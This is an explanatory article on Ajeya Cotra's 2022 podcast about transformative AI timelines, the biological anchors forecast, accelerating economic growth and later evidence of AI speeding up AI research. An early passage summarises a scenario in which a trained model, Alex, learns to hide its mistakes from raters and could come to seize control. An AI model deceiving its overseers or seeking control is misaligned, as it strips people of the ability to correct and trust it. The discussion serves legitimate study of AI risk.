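# Ajeya Cotra on the Future of Life Institute Podcast: "Thinking Clearly in a Rapidly Changing World" (November 2022)

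## What is this episode, and which forecast does it rest on?

*Ajeya Cotra on Thinking Clearly in a Rapidly Changing World* is a 45-minute podcast interview about how to reason, plan and live if artificial intelligence (AI) makes the world change much faster than it does today. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, released it on 10 November 2022, with Gus Docker as host. Cotra was then a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, now called Coefficient Giving, that funds work on risks from AI among other causes. In 2020 she had written a draft report of over 200 pages on when AI might transform the world, and much of what she told Docker builds on it.

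The interview was the last of three released a week apart. In the first, the Future of Life Institute's *Ajeya Cotra on Forecasting Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2022), released on 27 October, Docker took Cotra through the forecast itself. The second, the Future of Life Institute's *Ajeya Cotra on how Artificial Intelligence Could Cause Catastrophe* (2022), followed on 3 November. It centres on a fictional company, Magma, which is racing other companies to build the best system and trains a model, Alex, by having people rate its work on a wide range of tasks. Magma's safety staff deal with everyday problems such as rude replies or deleted files but don't take the risk of a takeover seriously. Training strengthens whatever earns a high rating, so if raters mark Alex down for the mistakes they find, it also favours hiding mistakes. Cotra argued that a capable enough system could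 emerge from this training with reason to seize control.

Docker and Cotra mostly leave that danger aside in the November episode. For about the first 15 minutes they compare two views of the future. Docker calls them the default picture, in which progress continues at roughly today's rate and radical technology is centuries away, and the accelerating picture, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising and centuries of progress may fit into years. They discuss how to tell which is right. They then talk about coping with rapid change, what a very good outcome would look like, and whether it is immoral to speed technology up. From about the 26th minute they discuss how concrete a vision of the future ought to be. They spend the rest of the episode on practical decisions, how Cotra could be wrong, and what would change if powerful AI were only ten years away.

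### What counts as transformative AI

Open Philanthropy uses "transformative AI" for AI with an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. In the first episode, Cotra quantified this as systems able to make the economy grow ten times faster. By her rough figures, the economy grew 0.1% a year before the Industrial Revolution and 1% a year after it. It now grows 2 to 3% a year, so transformative AI would mean growth of 20 to 30%. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan on AXRP, a podcast about research on AI risk, she described the same change as an economy that doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25 or so.

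The definition concerns what the systems could do if their owners sold them freely wherever they were profitable. A government that kept such a system for military use might therefore have transformative AI without an economic boom. Under the definition, the change could come from one general program or many specialised ones, and the programs need not match people at everything. Cotra thought the first transformative systems would probably be worse than humans at some things, most likely at learning something entirely new.

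In the November episode she used a looser version, AI that could "10X the pace of progress". The two versions can differ, because a tenfold speed-up in research might take years to show up in national income, and some of it might never show up. The looser wording also makes it clearer than the growth figure does that AI research is itself part of the progress that speeds up.

### How the biological anchors forecast works

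In her 2020 method, biological anchors, Cotra forecasts when transformative AI could arrive by estimating how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 techniques, and in what year a project could afford that much.

To answer the first question, the method starts from the brain. Cotra's colleague Joseph Carlsmith estimated how powerful a computer would need to be to match one. He consulted more than 30 experts and compared four ways of making the estimate (Carlsmith 2020, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*). He concluded that 10^15 (a quadrillion) simple operations per second, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, is more likely than not enough. Cotra gave the short argument for that figure on AXRP. Each connection between brain cells fires about once a second, and each firing is equivalent to one to ten operations. The cells may also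 do complicated things internally, but the connections outnumber them a thousand to one, so each cell would have to do a great deal of computation to change the total. Many people find this argument too simple for something as mysterious as the brain. Carlsmith looked for places where extra computation might happen and found most of them implausible, though the estimate is still uncertain by a couple of orders of magnitude.

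Cotra thought the brain was a useful guide to machines because evolution had pushed hard towards brains that do a lot on little energy, so engineers will probably struggle to build something that does the same work on vastly less. The computer scientist Hans Moravec and the futurist Ray Kurzweil had used this idea decades earlier. Forecasts in that tradition expected human-level AI roughly when a computer as powerful as a brain became cheap, which put it somewhere between 2010 and 2030. Cotra thought they had left out a larger requirement. A computer that could run a mind would still need the program, and finding the program means training it, which takes more computation than running it.

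Her estimate of that cost goes as follows.

1. Fix the size of the model. Cotra took about ten times the brain's figure. A transformative model needn't do everything a person does, which saves a factor of ten, but human designs tend to be a couple of orders of magnitude worse than nature's.
2. Work out how many adjustable numbers, or parameters, a model of that size would have, and from existing trends how many data points it takes to set them.
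3. Decide how long one data point lasts. This is the "effective horizon length": how long the model must act before anyone can tell whether it did well.
4. Multiply. Training computation equals operations per second, times seconds per data point, times the number of data points.

The third step is the hardest. For a language model, a data point can be a single word, guessed and checked at once. It could also be a ten-minute game of StarCraft, an hour spent on a mathematics problem before looking up the answer, or, in evolution, an animal's whole life, which either produces offspring or doesn't. If one training run gets feedback every second and another only every hour, the second should need about 3,600 times as much computation for the same number of data points. Nobody knew which kind of task a transformative model would have to learn from, so Cotra divided her probability among three ranges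 of horizon length and three anchors that draw on biology in other ways. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, a summary written with feedback from Cotra, gives the central estimates and the weight she put on each.

| Anchor | What training has to match | Operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-like model, feedback within 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
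| Genome | Brain-like model with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-like model, feedback within 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-like model, feedback within 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | All computation in nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The last 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is far too low. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10^23 operations to train, and even the short-horizon anchor is a billion times higher.

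Cotra acknowledged that the weights are matters of taste. She gave the lifetime anchor less weight because machine learning models had always needed far more practice than people to learn a task. She also gave less weight to any scenario in which a transformative model was already cheap, because if one cost only a million dollars, somebody would have bought it. As a check, she tried weighting all the anchors equally. The median hardly moved, but the chances of transformative AI within five or ten years changed considerably. This matters because Open Philanthropy cared most about those early years.

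The second question, affordability, is simpler to set out. According to Epoch AI, Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years until it had fallen a millionfold. Spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to a ceiling of 1% of the GDP of the world's richest country, a figure she based on megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project. And algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that reach the same performance with less computation, would halve the requirement every two to three years. The year in which the growing budget meets the shrinking bill is the year the model becomes affordable. (Algorithmic progress turned out much faster than this, and Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* blames it for most of the forecast's error.)

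Together, the two halves gave about an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050. When she posted the draft on the forum LessWrong in September 2020 (Cotra 2020, *Draft report on AI timelines*), she asked readers not to share the key graphics casually, because the conclusions did not yet represent Open Philanthropy's institutional view. She added that the particular estimates were "very much in flux".

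### Why an upper bound became a median

Strictly, the model estimates only when someone could afford to train a single giant network with roughly the methods of 2020. This is about the crudest route to transformative AI. If it would work by 2050, people should have transformative AI by then, either that way or by some cheaper way they discovered in the meantime, such as a collection of smaller specialised systems. So the date looks like an upper bound.

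Cotra still used it as a median. She told Docker that things are difficult and take time, that forecasts of this sort leave out complications, and that earlier ones had expected AI too soon. Money for computation also doesn't guarantee the other ingredients. In the first episode, she named a shortage of training data as one of the few things that could make her dates wrong by a lot. Scaling up existing methods might also never be enough, however much anyone spent. She had put the probability that some version of scaling would work at 80%.

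One consideration suggests an earlier date and several suggest a later one, and Cotra treated them as roughly cancelling out. This is reasonable, but the model doesn't measure the effect in either direction, so the 2050 median depends a good deal on judgement, in addition to the judgement used to set the weights.

### From 2050 to 2040

The November episode rests on AI timelines that Cotra had shortened before she spoke to Docker. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, published in August 2022, Cotra (2022) put the probability of transformative AI at 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. She recalled her 2020 position as roughly 15% by 2036, with a median of about 2050.

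The odds for 2036 had about tripled. The new curve also climbs steeply and then flattens, gaining 15 percentage points in the four years before 2040 and only ten in the decade after. This shape fits a view in which growing budgets drive the probability. Spending that starts small can double many times before it nears a ceiling, and after that each extra year adds less to the probability.

The biggest reason for the change, she explained in the first episode, was that she had lowered the bar for what a model must be able to do to be transformative. In 2020 she had given a lot of weight to the idea that such a model must learn new things as quickly as a person does. To train that ability, developers would have to give the model tasks in which it explores an unfamiliar system for hours, then does something useful with what it found. Feedback on such tasks comes slowly, which lengthens the horizon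 and raises the compute needed for training.

By 2022 she doubted that the first transformative systems would need this. Programming offers an unusual amount of data, much of which technology companies' employees produce in their ordinary work, and feedback is quick because code either passes its tests or fails them. A model could become very good at programming by seeing far more code than any human programmer has, even if it remained poor at handling anything truly new. A system that could do most software engineering could speed up AI research, which would then produce the more capable systems that the original definition described.

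Cotra gave Docker an example she called very simplistic. Suppose that in 2040 the field would still need ten years of human research to reach transformative AI. If it then has a system that makes AI progress ten times faster, that research takes one year, and transformative AI arrives in 2041 instead of 2050.

The arithmetic holds only if every part of the research speeds up. If half of those ten years were spent waiting for experiments to run on a limited supply of chips, and the new system sped up only the other half, the work would take five and a half years, a large saving but far less than tenfold. Cotra's premise was a system that speeds up progress as a whole, so her example isn't wrong, but its conclusion depends mostly on that premise. The lower bar also makes the two medians harder to compare, because some of the ten-year shift reflects a change of mind about which system would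 be enough to set off the transformation, and only some reflects faster progress than she had expected.

Another reason was that by 2022 she expected hardware, algorithms and spending to affect one another, whereas the 2020 model had projected each separately. Even narrow AI products would attract investment if they were exciting enough. The money would draw more people into research, and their work would improve both chips and algorithms, all before anyone had built a transformative system.

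## Why might the world speed up, and what would show that it is happening?

Docker's two pictures differ more in their dates than in their technology. In the Future of Life Institute episode, Cotra said that many people think humanity may one day spread through space or copy minds onto computers, but only in the year 3000 or 5000, too late to matter to anyone now alive. Suppose these discoveries need a thousand years of research at today's pace. The tenfold speed-up from a transformative system would alone cut that to a hundred years, but it would also speed up work on the system's successor. The successor might speed progress up a hundredfold, and the one after that a thousandfold. Cotra thought a thousand years of research could be done in five or ten this way.

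AI comes fairly late in her argument, though. It starts from the claim that growth has been speeding up since the beginning of civilisation.

### People, ideas and more people

For most of history, better farming fed more people, and more people came up with more ways to farm better. Until about 1800 most people lived near subsistence, so extra output mostly led to population growth. Roodman studied this pattern for Open Philanthropy in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). Ideas can drive such a loop because everyone can use the same idea. Roodman pointed out that a coronavirus particle can't pass a useful mutation to particles around the world, whereas people can share ideas through language.

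In its simplest form, the loop follows this equation:

dY/dt = aY^(1+b)

In the equation dY/dt = aY^(1+b), Y is the world's output, dY/dt is how fast output is rising, a is a constant, and b measures how strongly a bigger economy speeds up its own growth. Dividing by Y gives the growth rate, aY^b. If b is zero, the rate is always a, which is exponential growth. If b is negative, the rate falls as output grows. If b is positive, the rate rises with output, and output reaches infinity in 1/(b × g) years, where g is today's growth rate. For a world growing at 3% a year with b equal to 1, that is about 33 years.

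In Cotra's example, output takes 12 months to double, then 6, then 3, then 1.5, and so on. These times never add up to more than 24 months, so an unlimited number of doublings fits into two years. This is the case where b equals 1, so each doubling of output doubles the growth rate and halves the time to the next doubling. Weaker feedback delays the explosion but doesn't prevent it. If b is 0.5, for example, each doubling takes about 71% as long as the one before, and the total comes to 41 months.

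Tom Davidson, another Open Philanthropy researcher, devoted much of his early work on growth to Roodman's model. In *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, he reported that when the model is fitted to historical data, it gives a 50% chance that world output will be growing by at least 30% a year by 2043. Cotra told Docker that a naive extrapolation reaches infinity around 2050.

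Cotra expected growth to stay finite because the speed of light limits how quickly anyone could reach new resources, and research probably takes some minimum time however intelligent the researchers are. With these limits in mind, she concluded that growth would become radically faster than today's at some point before 2050 and then level off. The equation can't predict how high growth would go before leveling off. Roodman himself concluded that the range of possible futures is wide and includes collapse.

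A more awkward problem is that the loop stopped working. Once incomes reached a certain level, people stopped having more children as they got richer, and growth has not sped up since about 1880. A commenter on a forum copy of *Modeling the Human Trajectory* thought this needed little explanation. The commenter said that the economist Michael Kremer had fitted a similar model to population data going back a million years, that it had failed in the last couple of centuries, and that models of early growth usually fail eventually.

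Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, instead explains both the acceleration of the last 10,000 years and the steady growth of the last 150 by the link between output and population. In the models he finds most plausible, each new idea takes more effort than the last, so even steady growth needs an exponentially growing population. Growth accelerates only if rising output keeps increasing the population. Without that link, the models predict roughly the steady growth that occurred.

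AI could restore the link. A company can spend its revenue on chips and use them to run more AI workers, without waiting for more people to grow up. How well this loop works depends on how much human work the AI workers can do. If they can't do an essential step, a shortage of people at that step will slow the rest.

### Why many economists disagree

Cotra returned to this dispute in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview recorded on 20 October 2025 and released in February 2026. The host, Rob Wiblin, said some serious people expect AI to add 0.3 percentage points to annual growth, while others expect growth to peak at 1,000% a year or more. Cotra thought each camp was relying on a simple reading of history.

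People who expect slower change point to the last 100 to 150 years, when the leading economies grew by about 2% a year. Electricity, television, computers and the internet all arrived in that period without a visible jump in the growth rate. Economists often conclude that new technology keeps growth at 2%, and that growth would have slowed without it. On this view, AI would be the next invention to sustain that rate. Those who expect faster change look at the last 10,000 years, during which the rate rose from perhaps 0.1% in 3000 BC to today's 2%.

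Economists also distrust the ancient figures, and Cotra told Docker this was "totally fair". She later answered that both camps accept the Industrial Revolution, when growth rose from well below 1% to about 2%. This shows that the rate can change a great deal, but a single jump fits a one-off step about as well as it fits a feedback loop.

Cotra also objected that standard models of innovation produce constant growth only if economists choose the parameters to make it so. With slightly different parameters, growth would either keep accelerating or die out. The criticism is reasonable, but it supports stagnation as much as acceleration.

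Davidson's models already include the difficulty of finding new ideas, so it is a weaker objection than it looks. The difficulty slows growth when the supply of researchers is limited. AI would overcome it if the number of AI researchers grew faster than the difficulty.

The objection about bottlenecks is harder to answer. Any forecast of rapid change probably leaves out something slow, and people who expect slower change have seen many such forecasts fail. Cotra replied that when people name a specific bottleneck, it often explains why growth wouldn't reach 1,000%, but not why it would stay at 2% or even stop at 10%. So someone who expects faster change can accept most of the bottlenecks and still expect a transformed economy.

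Cotra, who admitted she leaned toward the faster side, wasn't sure why the camps still disagreed after so much argument. She did notice that each has a ready explanation for why the other gets it wrong. The slower camp thinks people always expect the next invention to change everything, while the faster camp thinks people always assume some bottleneck will turn up. We can't tell from either explanation whether machines can take over enough of the work this time, so it makes sense to look for early evidence.

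### The signs Cotra named in 2022

Docker told Cotra that an amazing new AI paper seemed to come out every month or even every week, and asked how to process it all. She doubted that people could tell much about which picture is right from the progress they experience over weeks or months. Research had been fast and the systems were impressive, but by 2022 the systems had not become a very large industry or added much to world output. She preferred slower signs that are harder to mistake.

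If her timelines were right, Cotra expected that by about 2032 economists would be remarking on surprisingly fast economic growth. They would have forecast 2.5%, but growth would have been 3 or 3.5% for several years, too long to be a rebound from a recession. It would also matter whether AI had caused the faster growth.

In September 2026 the economists Jason Furman of Harvard and Peter McCrory of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, discussed why AI's rapid improvement had not yet produced a visible surge in productivity. According to Zhao's 2026 report for the Chinese site Wallstreetcn, McCrory blamed the cost of reorganising, because large firms have to sort out their data and rearrange their work before a capable model is much use to them. From records of how people use Claude, he estimated that existing models could add 1.8 percentage points to annual growth in labour productivity.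 Added to the Congressional Budget Office's long-run growth forecast of 1.7%, this would give 3.5%, the top of Cotra's range. The 1.8-point estimate comes from an AI company, and most of that gain has yet to happen.

Cotra asked whether Google or a factory somewhere could use half its workforce in 2032 to do everything it did in 2022. McCrory's data suggested that AI makes skilled people more productive, with little sign of mass replacement, and US unemployment was 4.1%. But output per worker is a better measure than unemployment, because a firm that could halve its staff might instead keep everyone and do twice as much.

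Docker suggested **company valuations** as a sign, and Cotra thought it a pretty good idea. She expected the value of companies such as Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to keep climbing, partly because investors expected profits from AI. But a high valuation might mean modest revenue for a long time or high revenue for a short time, and the largest technology companies do a lot besides AI. Valuations are also the least direct of her signs, because they measure what investors expect.

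**Speed-ups that researchers report.** Cotra wanted to know how useful AI was to scientists, and whether people whose job is innovation said it made them faster. The best measurements concern programmers, and the results have changed quickly. In a randomised trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, models from early 2025 slowed experienced open-source developers down. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) found that newer models were clearly speeding developers up, but that the trial had become unreliable. Some developers refused to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the study, because they didn't want to risk having to work without AI. Others ran several AI agents at once, so nobody could tell how long a single task had taken.

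METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) tried to avoid this problem by giving everyone the same task, which was to make a script for training a model run faster. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of two Anthropic models. People using the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as people using Opus 4.6 got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The comparison is between two AI models, so the gain over working with no AI is presumably larger. The study was also a pilot with only one task, on which success is easy to measure.

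Of Cotra's signs, then, the reported speed-ups have arrived first, and they have arrived in the field that builds AI.

### Twice as fast at Anthropic

In her 80,000 Hours interview, Cotra said the ultimate measure would be observed productivity inside AI companies. She thought that if they were discovering things faster than before, that would be a very late but very clear signal. METR looked for this signal about a year later.

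METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, where they interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data, including the scores of unreleased models. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models around twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

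The public case rests on AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than its rivals do.

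METR guessed that AI itself accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the explanation, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

Outsiders can check only part of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Unreleased models also matter a good deal. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could still argue that progress jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos model, and otherwise kept its old pace.

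Most of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers, and acceleration on such tasks can have other causes. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an earlier speed-up that seemed to coincide with the arrival in 2024 of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. It warned that progress might not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are harder to verify. So a steeper curve doesn't by itself show that AI is improving AI. That conclusion depends on METR's 80%, and Anthropic redacted the reasons for that figure.

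### From doubled progress to tenfold researchers

Cotra had joined METR by then, but she didn't work on the assessment or see the unredacted version. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) called the assessment the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years. She argued in three steps that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made the researchers much more than twice as fast.

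1. **Better methods are only part of progress.** A model's capability depends on its effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by the gains from better methods. If computation keeps growing at its old pace, methods have to supply all of the extra speed. Suppose the two used to contribute equally. Doubling the total then requires methods to improve three times as fast. If methods used to contribute twice as much as computation, the answer is two and a half times. Cotra allowed for uncertainty and used two to three.
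2. **Researchers are only part of finding better methods.** They also need computation to test their ideas. Cotra assumed that labour and experiments matter equally, so that progress in methods is proportional to the square root of each. To go two to three times faster with no extra computation for experiments, labour has to speed up by the square of that, four to nine times.
3. **Ideas get harder to find.** Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so holding the new pace takes more and more labour. After several months of this, Cotra put the figure today at perhaps ten times.

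She called the result very uncertain. It roughly matches what Anthropic's staff say informally, that internal models make them about 12 times faster, although Cotra had told 80,000 Hours that self-reports have many limitations. She compared a tenfold speedup to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside. That differs from giving each researcher a team of ten, since ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one.

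The result depends mostly on the second step. The exact split between labour and experiments matters fairly little. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, used a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that gives labour 55% of the weight, which changes the range in Cotra's calculation from 4–9 to about 3.5–7. The assumption that experiments got no extra computation matters much more. Tadepalli argued that a company whose researchers become faster has strong reason to give them more computation. If computation for experiments grew in step with labour, researchers would need to be only two to three times faster at the second step, and Tadepalli estimated that AI's share of the acceleration would then fall below half. METR had ruled out faster growth in the computation used for training, but this is separate from the computation used for experiments.

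Even so, the result surprised professional AI forecasters. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI alone. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of that much acceleration by November 2026 below 4%.

On Cotra's assumptions, making researchers ten times faster only doubles the pace of AI progress. By the same arithmetic, if computation kept growing as before, a tenfold pace would require researchers to be 200 to 360 times faster, even before accounting for ideas getting harder to find. The loop she described to Docker, from ten to a hundred to a thousand, therefore looks more demanding than it sounded. But she also thought that better models would keep speeding researchers up, and that a naive extrapolation of this reaches superintelligence, AI far more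 capable than any human, within a year.

### Faster AI research is not yet a faster economy

METR measured how quickly one company improves its own product, but Cotra's definition of transformative AI concerns the whole economy, including physical work. AI that writes better training software still needs chips, which factories make using machines that other machines built from raw materials. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Cotra said that AI would have to automate this entire chain to close the loop fully, and that software would come first. She guessed that AI able to outperform the best human experts at any remote job would arrive in the early 2030s, and that getting robots to run the factories might take another year or two.

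The economists Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept more of this than one might expect. They think the explosion in AI capabilities is already happening, and they agree that a textbook growth model can produce explosive growth once machines replace labour. But they think growth above 10% is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, because it requires five things to be true together:

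- automation spreads quickly through the whole economy;
- people keep spending heavily on the things that machines make;
- somebody can afford to buy the output, and firms invest to produce it;
- AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of the value;
- automated research makes technology in general advance explosively.

METR's finding is relevant only to the part of the last of these that concerns AI. The second is the least obvious. When machines make something very cheap, people may spend less of their income on it and more on things that still need a person or a scarce resource. The fastest-growing part of the economy then makes up a shrinking share of the total.

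Moll and Imas also recommend thinking about the size of the economy before its growth rate. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by 4.7% a year, while one that grows by 16.6% a year is ten times as large after 15 years and a hundred times as large after 30. They have bet publicly that US output per person won't grow by 15% or more in any year through 2033.

They find a baseline of 4 to 5% more reasonable. This is higher than the 3 to 3.5% that Cotra named in 2022 as a sign of the accelerating world, so growth at her level in 2032 would no longer show which camp is right. Speed-ups further along the chain of physical production might show it. Cotra suggested measuring how much faster a solar panel factory that had really adopted AI could make panels, then doing the same for chips and for the machines that make them.

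## How did Cotra propose to reason about the future, and how have the forecasts fared?

Evidence from factories and growth figures takes years to come in, and people have to form a view of the future before it does. Docker asked Cotra how specific that view should be. He pointed out that a forecast of much faster growth is more likely to be right if it doesn't name a cause. "Growth will speed up" is true whenever "AI will speed up growth" is true, and in some other cases too. Each added detail lowers the odds. If a story has ten steps, each 80% likely given the steps before it, the whole story has an 11% chance of coming true. But Docker also thought naming the cause makes a forecast more useful.

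### Models and stories

In the Future of Life Institute episode, Cotra proposed going back and forth between abstract models and concrete stories. By a model she meant something specific, such as a chart that extends historical economic growth into the future. Such a chart gives people something to work with even though it isn't a story, whereas saying that the future will probably be crazy is not much use.

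Cotra thought models were better for forming general beliefs and making long-term forecasts, while stories were better for making plans, because it is hard to act on knowing only that growth might be very fast in the next 30 years. Stories also helped her check the models. She would have been uncomfortable believing in rapid change if no model suggested it was possible, or if she couldn't imagine a specific way it could happen. When a model and a story conflicted, she wanted to find out why and look for other evidence that showed which was wrong.

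This mostly answers Docker's point, because a story used as a test doesn't have to come true. When an abstract argument suggests that misaligned AI (AI with goals its makers didn't intend) is dangerous, Cotra recommended describing at least one way this could happen, and ideally several. Each story may be improbable, but the danger is real if any of them, or some variant nobody wrote down, could happen. If every story breaks down at the same step, the argument probably has a flaw. A vivid story can feel more likely than it is, so the probability should still come from the model.

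### The Age of Em

Docker asked whether people should write more books like Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* or Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em*, which are detailed enough to be wrong in specific ways. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) imagines that people learn to scan a human brain and run a working copy, called an em, on a computer. Employers copy the best workers in huge numbers, wages fall close to the cost of running an em, and the economy doubles every few weeks.

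Cotra was fairly sceptical of books like this. She said they try to cover every aspect of society and present their claims as obvious, with little care about which parts are uncertain. Her example was Hanson's claim that factories can reproduce themselves in a month, which she said had no supporting citation or analysis.

In his summary of the chapter on growth, Hanson bases a doubling time of a few weeks on both the time factories take today to duplicate their own mass and the historical trend in growth rates. The trend is weak support, though, because it covers only three eras: foraging, farming and industry.

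Later estimates suggest that a month is too short a doubling time for a whole economy using today's production methods. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) considers how fast robots and factories could multiply if AI did all the thinking but physical technology stayed the same. A year's output from US manufacturing is worth about half the physical capital used to make it, which suggests a doubling time of two years. Running factories day and night under better management might cut this to about one year. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a separate series of posts, puts the doubling time of a fully automated economy at about ten months with realistic downtime, or six if every plant ran nonstop.

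Some factories are much faster. A later part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates that machine tool makers could pay back their capital in about 29 days, but the economy as a whole also needs the output of slower industries. Forethought expects doubling times to eventually fall to weeks or even days as robots improve, so Hanson's figure might apply to a later stage.

The book has been charged with overconfidence, but Hanson calls its conclusions tentative. He assumes that ems are cheap and then applies standard economics, physics and social science, choosing some numbers because they are likely and others because they are simple. Most of the details are therefore claims about what would follow from ems, and because the book covers so much, readers can check whether its claims about wages, cities and politics are consistent. The weak point is the assumption itself. Hanson expected other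 kinds of AI to be less than halfway to human ability when ems arrived, but ordinary AI has advanced quickly while nobody can yet emulate a human brain. If ordinary AI can do the work before ems arrive, most of the book describes a world that will never exist, even if its reasoning is good.

### Is it safe to extend a trend?

Models can also go wrong, because many of them simply extend a trend. Docker said that someone who saw birth rates spike in the late 1950s might have predicted an overpopulated world by 2000, and someone who saw the Moon landings might have predicted a Moon colony by 2000 and a Mars colony by 2050. Growth that looks exponential often turns out to be the early part of an S-curve, which flattens as it approaches a limit.

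Cotra agreed that a trend contains little information and said what she had in mind was probably wrong. But trends can underestimate progress as well as overestimate it, so she saw no reason to depart from them in a particular direction. She also thought extrapolation would have done better in the past than many other strategies, especially relying on intuitions about what is absurd. She gave no tally of past forecasts to support this, and Docker admitted he had cherry-picked his examples.

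The birth rate example is less damaging than it looks, because American birth rates had been falling for more than a century before the baby boom. A forecaster with data from that longer period had reason to expect the spike to end. But this also shows how much a forecast depends on where its data start, and the same problem affects the dispute about economic growth.

The Moon landings are a closer match for AI. The US government paid for them to win a race, and NASA's budget peaked in 1966, three years before the first landing. A forecaster who watched the budget would have seen the slowdown coming. AI progress has also depended on companies' willingness to spend more each year, so before extending a trend, it makes sense to ask what is driving it and whether that can continue.

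### A 20 to 30% chance of a stall

Cotra described how she might be wrong when Docker asked her to imagine that they met again in 2070, in a world with self-driving cars, better virtual reality and better medicine but nothing radical. Her best guess was that people had never managed to train AI to do valuable work on its own. The systems might have stayed brittle and made too many stupid errors, or the training might have needed far more computation or data than anyone had. Investment would then have dried up, and the field would have entered a long "AI winter" in which few people thought about AI. She gave this at least a 20% chance, and maybe 30%.

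Three months earlier, Cotra had put the probability of transformative AI by 2050 at 60%, which leaves 40% for later or never. If the stall accounts for 20 to 30 points of that, 10 to 20 points remain for transformative AI arriving between 2050 and 2070. She had given 10 points to the decade before 2050, so the figures are consistent. They leave little probability for anything else, such as strict regulation, that might delay the technology until 2070.

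In the same August 2022 update, she described biases that she didn't know how to correct for. One made her slow to change her mind, because the more she revised her forecast, the less reasonable her old one would look. Others pushed her towards early dates. Most of her friends expected powerful AI soon, which also helped to justify their choice of career. They often told her that her timelines were too long and hardly ever that they were too short, although most people would have said the opposite. She also spent most of her time picturing fast-moving worlds and hardly any picturing slow ones. That is a problem for her own method, because she can't test a model fairly with stories if the model is right in all of them.

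### What happened to biological anchors

By early 2026, the biological anchors forecast looked too late, since most estimates for human-level AI then ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, reviewed the forecast that February and thought Cotra had been right about a great deal. Progress had come from scaling up computation, and her forecasts of spending and chip prices were close.

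Cotra underestimated algorithmic progress. She had assumed that better methods would make training about 30% more efficient each year, but the true figure was about 200%, a tripling. Raw computation alone grew 3.6-fold a year, as much as she had expected from hardware, spending and algorithms combined. With better algorithms included, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year. At that rate a millionfold increase takes less than six years, instead of the roughly 11 it would take at 3.6-fold.

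The 30% came mainly from a paper on image recognition, in which researchers found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a system from 2012, had halved every 16 months, a gain of about 68% a year. Cotra lowered this figure because large groups of researchers could work directly on a narrow benchmark, but nobody could do that for a transformative model that didn't exist yet. She should have raised it instead, because even 68% would have been far too low. According to Alexander, matching AlexNet was an easy task on which researchers had already found most of the improvements, while the most advanced models had much more room to improve. Cotra had said openly that she had spent the least time on this part of the forecast.

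To check how much the error mattered, John Crox put measured growth rates into Davidson's 2023 update of the model, and the median moved from 2043 to 2030. The choice of anchors, by contrast, hardly mattered, though it drew much of the early criticism. The highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, and keeping only the most plausible one, a brain-sized model that learns from tasks lasting hours to days, barely changes the date. Alexander couldn't tell whether this was good design or luck.

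Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of AI, had rejected the whole approach. He distrusted the anchors and expected a new kind of AI that no steady rate of algorithmic progress could represent, much as no amount of spending would have bought an aeroplane in 1900. Alexander found no such break from steady progress by early 2026. But Yudkowsky had also argued that AI would arrive before the 2050s, because people would find better methods if existing ones didn't get there sooner. That argument has held up well, and it counts against Cotra's choice to use an upper bound as her median.

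Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, defended the method as a useful way to set bounds on the date in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* (2021), though he agreed with most of the specific criticisms. An early arrival wouldn't refute an upper bound, because a bound on the latest likely date barely constrains how soon something might happen. It would, however, count against the 8% chance that Cotra's model gave to 2030.

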